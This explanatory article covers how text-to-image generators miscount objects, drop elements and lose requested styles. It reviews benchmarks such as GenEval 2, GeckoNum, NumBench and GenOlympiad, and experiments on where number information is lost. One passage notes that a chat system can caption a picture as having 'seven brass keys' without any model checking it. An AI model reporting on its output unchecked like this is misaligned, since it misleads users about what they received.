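# Wrong counts, missing elements and lost styles in text-to-image generation, and how to check for them

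## How a prompt becomes a picture, and what counts as a failure

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that produce a picture from a written description, the prompt. Some are part of commercial products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Images and Google's Nano Banana. Others, such as Stable Diffusion and several of the FLUX models from Black Forest Labs, have public weights, so researchers can run them and inspect how they work internally. Generated pictures have become sharp and well composed, but a picture that doesn't match its prompt usually looks as finished as one that does.

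A prompt's *specification* is everything in it that a picture can meet or break, and each separately checkable requirement is an *atom*. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 800 prompts, gives a workable rule for counting atoms. Every object, attribute, relation and number is one atom, while "a" and "and" add none, so "three pink pigs" has three. The prompt "seven brass keys and a folded map on a green table, as a linocut print" has eight atoms by this rule, plus a ninth for the linocut style, which GenEval 2 does not score. A linocut is a print from a design cut into a sheet of linoleum, with flat areas of ink, hard edges and often the marks of the gouge.

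| Atom | Kind | A picture that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| seven | count | six keys, or eight |
| brass | attribute | grey steel keys |
| keys | object | no keys at all |
| folded | attribute | a flat sheet without creases |
| map | object | keys alone on the table |
| on | relation | keys hanging on a wall behind the table |
| green | attribute | a brown table |
| table | object | keys and map on a blank background |
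| linocut print | style | a glossy photograph |

The split is partly a convention. "On" could count twice, once for the keys and once for the map, which would make ten.

### From the prompt to the picture

In many products, a language model first rewrites the user's prompt as a longer description. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, gives the example of a user who asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The rewrite puts the scarf on the otter, makes both animals cute and friendly, and adds a "warm, heartwarming style" that the user didn't request. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, the rewriter for Google's Imagen models is on by default and can rewrite the same prompt in different ways. For example, a raccoon "wearing formal clothes" gets a tuxedo in one version and a black jacket in the other. Microsoft Azure customers could not turn off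 rewriting for DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model.

Rewriting a prompt can help a good deal, but it can also make the result worse. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested image models on 801 deliberately hard prompts. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the share of tasks with every hard requirement met rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. A different rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, barely changed it (15.1%). The largest gain came on prompts with a hidden calculation, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, presumably because the language model can do the sum beforehand. On spatial prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol's rewrites lowered the score from 18.4% to 12.5%. A rewrite can also change the style. Adding "warm light glinting off worn brass" to the example would make the picture look more like a photograph.

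The *text encoder* then turns the prompt, rewritten or not, into vectors, roughly one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Encoders can only take a limited number of tokens. CLIP, which Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev use, takes 77, and Kamath and colleagues found that it cut off the ends of many rewritten prompts. They note that the lost words mostly concerned style, so losing them has little effect on a benchmark that does not score style. The loss could matter a great deal for a linocut, although both of these models have a second encoder that may carry the rest of the prompt.

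Most diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, for example, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) build theirs from an encoder for the prompt's content, a denoising network, and an autoencoder that translates between pixels and a smaller array of numbers. Next, the system fills that array with random values, called the *starting noise*. A number called the seed determines these values, so a new seed gives a new picture for the same prompt. The noise already has some influence on how many objects will appear.

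The denoising network now works on the array repeatedly, often for a few dozen steps. At each step it takes the current array *x*, the step number *t* and the text vectors *c*, and it estimates the noise still present, ε(*x*, *t*, *c*). The sampling program removes part of that estimate and passes the result to the next step. The text enters at every step through cross-attention, the operation by which each image region draws on the vectors of particular words. Many systems also strengthen the influence of the text by running the network a second time with an empty prompt, ∅, and exaggerating the difference:

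guided estimate = ε(*x*, *t*, ∅) + *w* · [ε(*x*, *t*, *c*) − ε(*x*, *t*, ∅)]

Setting *w* above 1 pushes the picture harder towards the prompt. But the formula applies one weight to the whole text. It has no separate term for "seven", so raising *w* does not target whichever atom the picture is missing. Flow models, which are closely related, predict a direction of travel instead of the noise, and their other parts work in the same way. After the last step, the autoencoder expands the array into pixels.

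A second family of systems generates the picture as a sequence of image tokens, each a code for a small piece of the image. The network uses the prompt and the tokens so far to assign probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. A decoder then turns the finished sequence into pixels. The randomness comes from these draws instead of from a starting array. Some systems combine the two approaches.

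Outsiders often cannot tell which design a closed product uses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), for example, has one paragraph on training data and nothing on architecture. Researchers therefore study the mechanisms in open models. Applying their findings to closed models requires a further inference, though usually a plausible one.

### Why nothing in these steps counts the keys

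The training explains the omission. To train a diffusion model, developers take an image with its caption, add a known amount of noise ε, and adjust the network so that its estimate comes closer to that noise. The quantity they minimise is the average of

‖ε − ε(*x*, *t*, *c*)‖²

over many images, noise samples and steps. This is an error summed over all positions of the array. The number of objects matters to it only in so far as the number affects those values, and a picture of six keys has nearly everything in common with a picture of seven: the metal, the shadows, the spacing, the table. Token-based systems learn to assign high probability to the next token in captioned images, which has the same character. In both cases the developers reward resemblance to the pictures that go with such captions.

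Many developers add a later training phase in which people, or a model trained on people's votes, compare pictures, and the developers adjust the generator towards the winners. Each vote is on the whole picture, so an attractive print with six keys can beat a dull one with the correct seven. Developers can also reward correct counts directly, using an automatic counter. This reward shapes the network's tendencies during training, but the system doesn't use it to check the picture a user receives.

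Some products add steps around the generator, which limits the claim. According to OpenAI's system card, a safety model examines the finished image before the user sees it, but it looks for policy violations, not the wrong number of keys. Google's *Image generation with Gemini* describes the default "Thinking" process in Gemini 3 Pro Image as refining the composition before generation. ChatGPT Images 2.0 is an exception because it can double-check its own output, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026). This added step could catch a missing key, but a user who wants to rely on it would need to know how often it misses one.

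### The three failures and what lies next to them

A *wrong count* is a number of objects other than the requested one. Eight keys are as wrong as six.

A *dropped element* is a requested object or detail that is absent from the picture. Research papers also call this neglect. For example, the map may be missing, or it may appear without its folds. Too few keys is a wrong count, but no keys at all is both a dropped element and a wrong count.

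*Style drift* is a departure from the requested medium, technique or manner, usually towards the model's default look. A photograph in place of the linocut is a clear case. Reasonable judges could disagree about intermediate cases, such as a smooth digital illustration with a few gouge marks laid over it.

These failures differ from ordinary drawing defects. A hand with six fingers or a key whose shaft melts into the table looks wrong even to someone who hasn't read the prompt, but six well-drawn keys look fine to that person even if the prompt asked for a different number. In an earlier study of the original GenEval benchmark, Kamath and colleagues asked annotators separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so that one judgment would not influence the other. Models that produce realistic images can still fail to follow the prompt. Jeong and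 colleagues describe diffusion models with impressive realism that score above 80% on GenEval's single-object tasks but often below 50% on its tasks with several objects. Their example is Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 model, and newer systems do better on that benchmark.

The prompt can also leave details open, and a picture can't get those wrong. The example does not fix the shape of the table, the way the map folds, or whether the keys lie in a row or a heap. Some prompts leave nearly everything open. Kamath and colleagues cite a prompt from another benchmark that describes the flavours of an aged wine on the palate, and it is hard to say what a correct picture of that would contain. They avoid the problem by composing their prompts from templates.

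A picture with six visible keys is a borderline case, because the seventh might be under the map. The prompt does not forbid the map or another key from covering it. But a check can use only what is visible, and if hidden keys counted, no picture with too few keys would ever fail. It is therefore sensible to require seven keys that a viewer can find.

### Strict and averaged scores

Suppose the generator returns a fine linocut with everything in place except that there are six keys. How good is it? Let *a*ᵢ be 1 if the picture satisfies atom *i* and 0 if it does not, for a prompt with *N* atoms. Then

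averaged score = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) / *N*

strict score = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ

The picture gets seven of the eight content atoms right, so its average is 87.5% and its strict score is 0. If the linocut counts as a ninth atom, which this picture satisfies, the average rises to 88.9% and the strict score stays at 0. The longer the prompt, the less one miss lowers the average. For a set of pictures, the averaged score is the mean of the pictures' averages, and the strict score is the share of pictures with every atom right.

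Scoring by atom makes a system look much better than scoring by whole prompt. Human annotators in the GenEval 2 study found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image satisfied 84.4% of atoms but only 31.0% of whole prompts. Most of that gap arises because a prompt passes only if every atom in it does. The benchmark has equal numbers of prompts at each length from three to ten atoms, so if each atom succeeded independently with a probability of 0.844, about 36% of prompts would be fully correct. The observed figure is somewhat lower, but the comparison is rough because the annotators labelled only part of the benchmark and atoms differ in difficulty, with counts, spatial relations and verbs failing more often than objects.

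Newer systems still fall short on hard prompts. In the GenOlympiad tests, Nano Banana Pro, the best of the dedicated image models, scored 23.9 out of 100 on the strict measure and 40.0 on the relaxed one. The relaxed measure gives weighted partial credit, but a picture that fails any of the easy questions gets zero, so it is harsher than a plain average. Hu and colleagues chose the GenOlympiad prompts for their difficulty, so neither score estimates how often an ordinary request goes wrong.

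The strict score is the one to use for someone who needs a picture of seven keys. The average is useful to a developer who wants to know which kinds of atom fail, and it can also be used to tell a near miss from a picture that is wrong throughout.

### Checks from outside the generator

An *outside check* is a test that uses only the original prompt and the finished picture. A person who counts the keys performs one. So does a detector, a model that draws boxes around objects of a named category, or a vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in text. These checks pass some pictures that break the specification and fail some that meet it, but their results at least depend on the pixels.

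The language model writes the rewritten prompt before the picture exists, so this text can't be used to check what the picture shows. It is easy to mistake for a description because it can arrive with the image. Google's interface can return it in the same record (it does so when the original is under 30 words, and the example has fifteen), and OpenAI's returns a similar field. If the text contains "seven brass keys", the request for seven survived the rewriting. If "linocut" is missing, the style was probably lost before the generator started, but the picture may still be a photograph even when the word is present.

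A caption written afterwards is not much better, because a chat system with the request still in its context can produce "Here are your seven brass keys" without any model having examined the image.

A picture should also be judged against the original prompt, not the rewritten one. Kamath and colleagues do this even when the generator worked from a rewrite. In the example of the cat and the otter, the user's words leave open which animal has the scarf, so a picture with the scarf on the cat meets the request even though it contradicts the rewrite. Judging by the rewrite could also pass a picture that fails the request, which is worse. If a rewriter turned "seven brass keys" into "several brass keys", a picture with five would match the rewrite but not the request.

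## How often the count is wrong, and how the error grows with the number

The exact-match rate, the share of images that contain exactly the requested number of objects, depends most on how large that number is. Leading systems now draw two, three or four objects correctly in most images, but they make frequent mistakes from about five upwards, and no system tested above fifty does well at those counts. When asked for seven objects, such as seven keys, the best system with published figures for each number gets the count right only slightly more than half the time.

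### Up to ten objects

Those figures come from *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025). Zhao, Wang and colleagues gave several generators short prompts like "7 kangaroos" and counted the objects by hand. The table gives the exact-match rate in per cent for three of the generators: OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator, FLUX.1-pro, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after extra training with Flow-GRPO, which rewards a model for good outputs.

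| Requested number | GPT-4o | FLUX.1-pro | SD 3.5 Medium + Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 87.5 | 97.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 82.5 | 97.5 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 76.3 | 95 |
| 5 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 43.8 |
| 6 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 30 |
| 7 | 55 | 37.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 57.5 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 65 | 52.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

Each rate comes from 80 images for numbers up to five and 40 for larger numbers, so small differences mean little. GPT-4o drew the right number of objects in 22 of 40 images when asked for seven and in 26 of 40 when asked for nine, a difference that could easily be chance. Its fall to 5 of 40 at ten is too large to be chance. FLUX.1-pro's recovery at nine, from 8 correct images to 21, is also hard to attribute to chance. Nine objects fill a three-by-three grid, which may make that number easier to draw correctly, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

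The Flow-GRPO model matches GPT-4o on counts up to four, but at seven it gets only one image in 40 right. Training that mostly rewarded small counts would explain this. The drop is a good reason not to infer performance at seven from the original GenEval benchmark, whose counting prompts stop at four.

Small open models can do worse even at low numbers. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), a study of how number words affect these models, tested FLUX.2 [klein], a four-billion-parameter model, on 64 types of object. SAM 3, a model that finds and outlines objects of a named category, found the requested number in 66% of images when the prompt asked for two objects, 52% for four, 20% for six and 9% for eight. Some of these misses may be SAM 3's own errors.

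Still, the best systems have improved a great deal since 2024. The short prompts that Zhao and colleagues used come from GeckoNum, a benchmark that Kajić, Wiles and colleagues presented in *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (2024). For that paper, five people counted the objects in each image from twelve models without seeing the prompt. DALL-E 3 was the best of these models at exact numbers, with 45.2% correct over all prompt types. On the short prompts, its rate fell from 94% for one object to 76%, 67% and 44% for two, three and four. For prompts requesting seven objects, it drew seven in about 9% of the images and more than ten in 43%. A year later, GPT-4o drew seven correctly in 55% of images, about six times as often.

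The first of GeckoNum's three tasks tested exact numbers. The second tested vaguer quantities, such as "many" or "a few", and zero. The models handled "many" fairly well, but DALL-E 3 got only 48% of the prompts with "no" right, such as a cake with no candles, and Stable Diffusion 3 got 5%. The third task tested fractions and parts, such as one apple and half of another. Most models scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing. This is weak evidence of how well they handle fractions, because some pictures got half the marks just for containing the right object.

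For one to four objects, ten of the twelve models were significantly more accurate when the prompt spelled out the number ("three") than when it used a digit. Nine did better with common nouns than with rare ones. DALL-E 3 showed neither effect, so better systems may no longer have these weaknesses.

### From eleven to thirty

In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen systems from 2023 to early 2025 on requests for one to fifteen objects. The prompts varied in object, scene and style. Accuracy was roughly 60–80% for one to five objects and 10–30% for six to ten. For eleven to fifteen, only Imagen-3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Hunyuan exceeded 10%.

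Even these figures come from lenient scoring. Each system made four images per prompt, and Guo and colleagues counted the prompt as a success if at least one was right. A score of 10% therefore means that between 2.5% and 10% of the individual images were correct, depending on how many of the four were right for each successful prompt. The five annotators also agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement).

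The newer FLUX.2 [klein] is hardly better in this range. In the *Same Layout, Different Count* test, people counted the objects in 80 of its images for requests of 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30, and found the requested number in 10 of them (12.5%). Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 4% on the same requests. For requests of 20, 25 and 30 objects, the median counts for FLUX.2 [klein] were 19, 20 and 9, so asking for more objects can produce fewer.

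### Whether the error grows in proportion

People recognise up to about four objects without counting. When they estimate larger groups, the spread of their answers grows in proportion to the true number, a pattern psychologists call Weber's law. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024), in *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, tested whether image generators behave in the same way. They requested one to ten apples, people, butterflies or dots from three models, made 50 images for each combination, and counted the objects by hand. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was right in 33.3% of cases, DALL-E 2 in 38.7% and DALL-E 3 in 47.7%. The researchers discarded images with malformed objects or an unclear number, so the failure rate over all images was probably higher.

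By the criteria that psychologists use for young children, DALL-E 3 was a "four-knower", reliable up to four and no further. Children usually go from that stage to real counting, which has no fixed upper limit. To test for Weber's law, Testolin and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithms of the scatter and the average:

log SE(*n*) = α + β · log μ(*n*)

Here μ(*n*) is the average number of objects drawn for a request of *n*, and SE(*n*) measures how widely those numbers scatter. A slope β of 1 means the scatter is proportional to the average. DALL-E 3's slopes for the four kinds of object lay between 0.85 and 1.10, and none differed significantly from 1. This pattern resembles human estimation, although a fit to at most ten points could miss a moderate departure from 1. The other two models showed this proportionality for some kinds of object but not for others.

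Exact matches become rare at large numbers even if the typical error stays the same percentage of the number requested. For illustration, if the counts followed a bell curve centred on the request, with a standard deviation of 15% of it, about 60% of pictures would be exactly right for four objects, 37% for seven, 18% for fifteen and 5% for fifty. But the average miss would be 12% of the request in every case. A falling exact-match rate therefore doesn't show that a generator's counts become less accurate relative to the request. Testing that requires a score that measures the error as a share of the request.

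NumBench has one. To build this benchmark, Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, wrote 640,000 prompts covering 1,600 categories of object and every number from 1 to 100. Half of the prompts request one category and half request two, each with its own number. Some leave the arrangement open, while others specify a grid, a scene or a random layout. For a single category, the score is

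max(0, 1 − |counted − requested| / requested)

A picture with six keys instead of seven scores 0.86, so a score of 0.692 doesn't mean 69% of pictures are right. The counts come from three object detectors, each detection is weighted by the detector's confidence, and even a correct picture can score below 1.

The table shows the average score on prompts with one category. SDXL and FLUX.2 [dev] are general open models. CountGen and Bounded Attention are specialised methods. CountGen conditions the picture on the requested number, and Bounded Attention controls where each subject goes.

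| Method | 1–25 | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | .553 | .360 | .222 | .076 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | .560 | .367 | .231 | .081 |
| Bounded Attention | .623 | .442 | .284 | .110 |
| CountGen | .692 | .485 | .311 | .129 |

From left to right, CountGen's average miss grows from about 31% of the request to 87%. Under Weber's law, these scores would stay level. At a request for 88 objects, its score of .129 corresponds to finding about 11, or to overshooting by nearly as much. The five commercial systems show the same decline. None reached .75 for 1–25 objects, and none exceeded .16 for 76–100.

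Part of the decline may come from errors in counting the generated objects. Crowded objects are small, and detectors can overlook them. People have trouble too. When three annotators counted the same images, their agreement (again Fleiss' kappa) was .82 for requests up to 25, .58 for 26–50 and only .33 for 76–100. The correlation between detectors and people was also weak for 76–100, at about .40, so Wadhwa and colleagues treat everything above fifty as a stress test. Up to fifty, though, the correlation was above .80, and every method in the table already loses more than a quarter of its score between the first two ranges, so the error does seem to grow faster than the number of objects requested.

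NumBench is a poor guide to what users of current products will get, for two reasons. Half the prompts contain terms meant to make objects harder to count, such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped". Also, Wadhwa and colleagues collected the commercial images between January 2025 and July 2026. The OpenAI images date from January and February 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3, so they don't measure the performance of GPT-4o's generator or its successors. On a separate set of 243 more natural prompts, all for fewer than ten objects, none of the nine systems scored above .67.

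### The newest systems on hard prompts

GenOlympiad, the set of deliberately hard prompts by Hu and colleagues, covers recent systems. One of its nine groups of prompts, "quantity and precision", includes large numbers of objects, exact ratios, angles and instrument readings. Many of these prompts have a further complication. For example, the number may apply only to the caps of one colour in a mixed pile, or to the empty seats in a partly occupied row. A simpler prompt, one of the examples that guided the writing of the benchmark, specifies exactly 37 red M&M candies, scattered on a wooden table and clearly separate. GPT-Image-2 and ByteDance's Seedream both failed it.

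On this group, Nano Banana Pro had a strict score of 17.1%, the highest of the dedicated image models. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 13.2% (12.7% in a second run), and Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 10.4%. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that wrote code to draw the pictures for this test, scored 40.8%. It failed most of these tasks even though a program can repeat a drawing instruction exactly 37 times.

To find hard prompts, Hu and colleagues tested candidates on five models and kept only those on which the models did badly. Two of the five were GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, so the selection may have lowered their later scores. Comparing GPT-Image-2.5 with GPT-Image-2's 5.2% therefore probably overstates the improvement. The scores also combine counts with angles and readings, so they don't show how often GPT-Image-2.5 or Nano Banana Pro would draw seven keys. A rate higher than GPT-4o's 55% seems likely,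 but that is an extrapolation.

### Whether rewording the request helps

Breaking a large number into smaller ones that a model may draw more reliably, such as asking for three rows of four objects instead of twelve, generally made results worse when Guo and colleagues tried it on their fifteen systems. The original prompts succeeded 42% of the time. Success fell to 26% when the prompt gave the number as a product ("3 times 4 watermelons"), 23% when it gave a sum, 34% when it asked for a grid, and 20% when it stated where the objects should go. A few systems improved slightly, such as DALL-E 3, which went from 36% to 38% with products. A product could not have helped with seven keys, because seven is prime and the prompt would read "1 times 7".

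The grid did the least harm, and two other sources suggest that regular arrangements are easier. Of the three layouts NumBench specifies, grids had the highest average score, .45 against .31 for scenes and .32 for random placement. Wadhwa and colleagues don't report a comparable average for prompts that leave the layout open, so these scores don't show that adding a grid to a prompt improves the count. The instructions for writing GenOlympiad prompts exclude exact counting on regular layouts because models do it too well.

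A newer result suggests that rewording prompts can help. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the GenOlympiad prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score on quantity and precision rose from 13.2% to 24.3%, while its two runs with the original prompts differed by only half a point. PromptEnhancer-32B, the other rewriter, raised the score to only 16.7%. Rewording may have helped here and not in the 2025 test because the rewriter can adapt its text to each prompt, whereas Guo and colleagues used fixed templates, or because the generator follows long instructions better. The score also covers kinds of precision other than counting, so much of the gain may have come from those. The 2025 test shows that simple arithmetic phrasing did not fix wrong counts in the systems of that time.

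### Kinds of wrong count

Models differ in whether they tend to draw too many objects or too few. All twelve models in GeckoNum tended to draw too many. DALL-E 3 rarely drew too few, while the others sometimes left the object out entirely. FLUX.2 [klein] tends to draw too few. SAM 3's median count for its images was 4 when six objects were requested and 5 when eight were. Detectors that overlook objects can exaggerate such a shortfall, so Wadhwa and colleagues draw no general conclusion from their scores about whether models draw too many or too few.

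Sometimes a picture has no definite count. Two keys may share a shaft, or the edge of the frame may cut through a third. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) labelled such cases separately in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, which examined 6,240 images from Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev. They called an image valid only if a person could count the requested objects reliably. Merged, cropped, hidden or malformed objects could make it ambiguous, and a missing or wrong object made it a clear failure.

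Even requests for two to four objects can often fail if the object is awkward, such as a traffic light. In the test portion, 87.78% of Qwen-Image-2512's traffic-light images were valid, compared with 15.56% (28 of 180) of FLUX.2-dev's. Judgements of traffic-light images are also less certain. Two annotators agreed on whether an image was countable in 85.56% of cases, compared with 94.29% in a broader sample. When both accepted an image, they always agreed on the number.

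When a prompt asks for two categories, the picture can also have the right total but the wrong number of each. Wadhwa and colleagues give the example of a prompt for three cats and two dogs that produces five cats. A check of the total would pass it. NumBench scores each category separately. The cats are off by two thirds of the requested number and the dogs by all of it, so the picture gets 1/6. The same error can happen with attributes, as when five kittens appear but the split between ginger and grey is wrong.

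Adding a second kind of object also makes each count harder to get right. In GeckoNum, Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy on small numbers fell from 82% with one kind of object to 42% with two, and DALL-E 3's fell from 76% to 48%. If Stable Diffusion 3 had got each count right 82% of the time independently, both would have been right in about 67% of images (0.82 × 0.82), so the need to get two counts right explains only part of its drop. These systems are old, but the result is a reason for caution with the keys, which have to share the picture with a map.

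Finally, the number of objects a generator draws may depend more on the starting noise than on the number requested. Zhao and colleagues found this in versions of FLUX.1-dev that they had trained on drawings with known numbers of animals. They kept the starting noise fixed and varied the kind of animal and the requested number, from 30 to 50. One starting noise tended to give 23 animals and another 40, largely regardless of the request. Both tendencies appeared again in a second model trained on twenty times as many pictures.

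## Where the requested number is lost

Because the starting noise influences the count so much, the word "seven" in a prompt may have little effect. For the number to affect the picture, the network must learn the word's meaning from its training captions, the text encoder must keep it distinct from other numbers, the denoising network must act on it before the arrangement of the picture settles, and the objects must come out separate. In experiments on open models, larger requests between two and eight usually produce more objects, though often not the right number. Above ten, the count in some models no longer rises or falls consistently with the request, even when the text encoder still distinguishes the numbers.

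### Training captions

A likely cause of wrong counts is that web captions mention large numbers less often than small ones. Jeong and colleagues sampled captions from LAION-2B, a collection of captioned images that many diffusion models learned from, and used a language model to find those in which a number from one to ten counts physical things. Stable Diffusion 3 tended to draw the more common numbers correctly more often. But large numbers are also harder to draw, so the correlation doesn't show that rarity causes the errors.

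To separate the two explanations, Jeong and colleagues trained small diffusion models, with about 90 million parameters, from scratch on scenes they rendered with their own tool, MOSAIC. The counting scenes contain one to ten spheres that never overlap. The models receive the number as a code with one slot for each of the ten options, so no text encoder can lose it. A separate classifier then counts the spheres in the generated pictures. The training sets had 2,000, 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 pictures. Every number was equally common in the uniform sets, while small numbers were more common in the skewed sets. The largest skewed set had 22,550 pictures of one sphere and 3,000 of ten.

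With 2,000 pictures, the models were almost perfect because they had memorised the training set. Accuracy dropped sharply at 10,000 and 50,000 pictures, which were too many to memorise but too few to learn the general rule from, and recovered at 100,000. Skewed numbers made the drop worse, but it also happened with uniform ones. Models that only had to learn the colours or relative positions of two objects stayed above 90% at every size, even with skewed data. When Jeong and colleagues put up to ten objects in those scenes, accuracy at 10,000 pictures also fell, though less than for counting. They conclude that scene complexity matters more than imbalance in the data.

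The experiments support this well for numbers up to ten, but it may not hold for larger numbers. Even the rarest number in the skewed sets made up 3% of the pictures, and captions that mention 37 of something are probably far rarer.

In the sets of intermediate size, counting accuracy often peaked early in training and then declined, starting with the highest numbers, while the training error kept falling. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 captioned images, the error also fell and the model got better at spatial relations, but its counts got worse. The training error can fall while counting gets worse because it does not measure the count.

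Counting became much easier when each sphere had to lie in one of ten fixed sectors of the picture. But a single sphere always occupied the first sector, two spheres occupied the first and second, and so on, so the model could succeed by learning which sectors to fill for each of the ten codes. The result shows that free placement is a large part of the difficulty, but it doesn't show that the models learned to count. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect in much larger models that they fine-tuned on drawings of up to fifty animals. With animals in a grid filled from the top left, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large reached an exact-match rate of 52.7%, compared with 18.8% for random placement. For FLUX.1-dev, the rates were 35.5% and 20.0%.

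A model may also be able to draw seven objects, and to draw brass objects, but fail to draw seven brass objects. To test this, Jeong and colleagues gave the spheres one of ten colours, which makes a hundred combinations of colour and number, and withheld between ten and eighty of them from training. Every colour and every number still appeared in some other combination. The more combinations they withheld, the less accurate the models were on the missing ones, and larger training sets only partly helped. When half the combinations were missing, wrong counts were typically off by one, so the models had at least learned roughly what the numbers meant. Unfamiliar spatial relations caused the most trouble, followed by unfamiliar counts and then unfamiliar pairs of colours.

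Zhao and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not solve the problem. They fine-tuned three models with 2.5 to 12 billion parameters on up to 500,000 drawings, but when asked for 1 to 50 animals, the models drew the exact number less than 23% of the time. The researchers blame the diffusion architecture itself. That may be too strong, because they trained only a small add-on to each model, for at most 10,000 steps.

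### The text encoder

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one of the vectors that CLIP produces for the prompt contains the rough size of the requested number. This matters because no later stage could tell "twelve" from "twenty-five" if the encoder turned them into the same vectors. Liang Yue and Eric Vance tested this in *Same Layout, Different Count* by fitting a regression that estimates the requested number from that vector. They left one number word out of the fitting each time and then estimated it. The estimate for a large number fell on the correct side of another number in 89% of comparisons, against 98% for small numbers.

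The denoising network may not be able to use that information. Zhao and colleagues tested this by turning the generator into a classifier. They added noise to a picture of rabbits and had FLUX.1-dev estimate the noise under captions that differed only in the number, from 1 to 50. They counted the caption with the smallest error as the model's answer. The model was right 2.5% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. Fine-tuning on 5,000 drawings raised this to 3.3%. The answers still clustered around 14 for small groups and around 30 for large ones, so the network could tell few from many. But a caption with the wrong number often produced an error as small as the right caption's, or smaller. During training, such a network gets little correction for confusing neighbouring numbers.

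### Changing only the number

With the usual settings, a diffusion model gives the same picture for the same prompt and starting noise. Yue and Vance generated, for example, "a photo of twelve cribs", then asked for twenty-five cribs from the same noise, so that any difference between the two pictures came from the number word.

Their main measure, which they call order, covers pairs of requests *c* and *c*′, where *c*′ is the larger. If *n*(*c*) is the number of objects in the picture for request *c*, then

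order = Pr[ *n*(*c*′) > *n*(*c*) | *n*(*c*′) ≠ *n*(*c*) ]

This is the share of pairs in which the larger request gives more objects, leaving out pairs with equal counts. A value of 1 means that the larger request always gives more, and 0.5 means that it is as likely to give fewer as more. If a request for twelve cribs gives 9 and a request for twenty-five gives 14, both counts are wrong, but the pair is still a success because the larger request gave more cribs.

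For comparison, Yue and Vance simulated a generator that only estimates, by multiplying the requested number by a random factor. Most of its counts fall within about 35% to 55% of the target. For requests of 12 to 30, it draws the exact number in only 5–7% of images, about as rarely as the weaker real models, yet its order for requests of 12 to 25 is .72 to .80.

The table gives results for five open models. The pictures cover sixteen types of object, with one starting noise each, and people who didn't know the request counted the objects in each picture. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

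| Model | Order, requests of 2–8 | Order, requests of 12–25 | Median count when asked for 12 / 25 / 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | .90 | .47 (.30–.64) | 4 / 2 / 1.5 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | .80 | .57 (.43–.69) | 6.5 / 8.5 / 4.5 |
| SDXL | .89 | .65 (.53–.78) | 14 / 18 / 18 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | .89 | .73 (.62–.84) | 12 / 20 / 9 |
| Qwen-Image | .99 | .78 (.65–.90) | 12 / 16 / 15 |
| Simulated estimator | .85–.92 | .72–.80 | |

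All five models respond to small numbers, including seven. When one of them draws six keys instead of seven, the likely reason is that the number word's effect on the count is imprecise. For small numbers, Qwen-Image's counts follow the order of the requested numbers almost perfectly, but it drew exactly eight objects in only half of the images that called for eight.

Above ten, FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image still respond about as well as the simulated estimator, while the order for FLUX.1-dev and SD 3.5 Medium is close to chance. The intervals are wide because there are only sixteen types of object, but FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image also came out ahead when Yue and Vance compared the models type by type. The choice of object matters too. SDXL scored .78 on a different set of objects, which Yue and Vance had selected because a detector could easily find them. Several models did particularly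 badly when asked for thirty objects, and FLUX.1-dev typically drew just one or two.

### When the number word acts

Yue and Vance tested whether a large number takes effect too late, after the picture's arrangement has settled, by swapping a different number into the prompt for only five or six steps and then restoring the original. In the three models they tested this way, swapping in a small number moved the count towards that number only during the first steps. In SD 3.5 Medium, swapping in a large number during those steps changed 64% of the counts, but only 46% of those changes went in the right direction. Writing the original number in digits changed about as many counts. The large number therefore took effect early enough, but the network responded to it much as it would to an irrelevant change of wording.

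Yue and Vance then tried to give SD 3.5 Medium a direction for large numbers. Amplifying the difference between the network's outputs for two requests during the first ten steps did not help. They also measured how the output changes between "two" and "four" and added this change to a request for twelve, but the median count fell from 8 to 4. They also raised the guidance weight *w*, which strengthens the effect of the whole prompt. The exact-match rate for requests of 12 to 30 stayed below 4% at every setting from 1.5 to 10.

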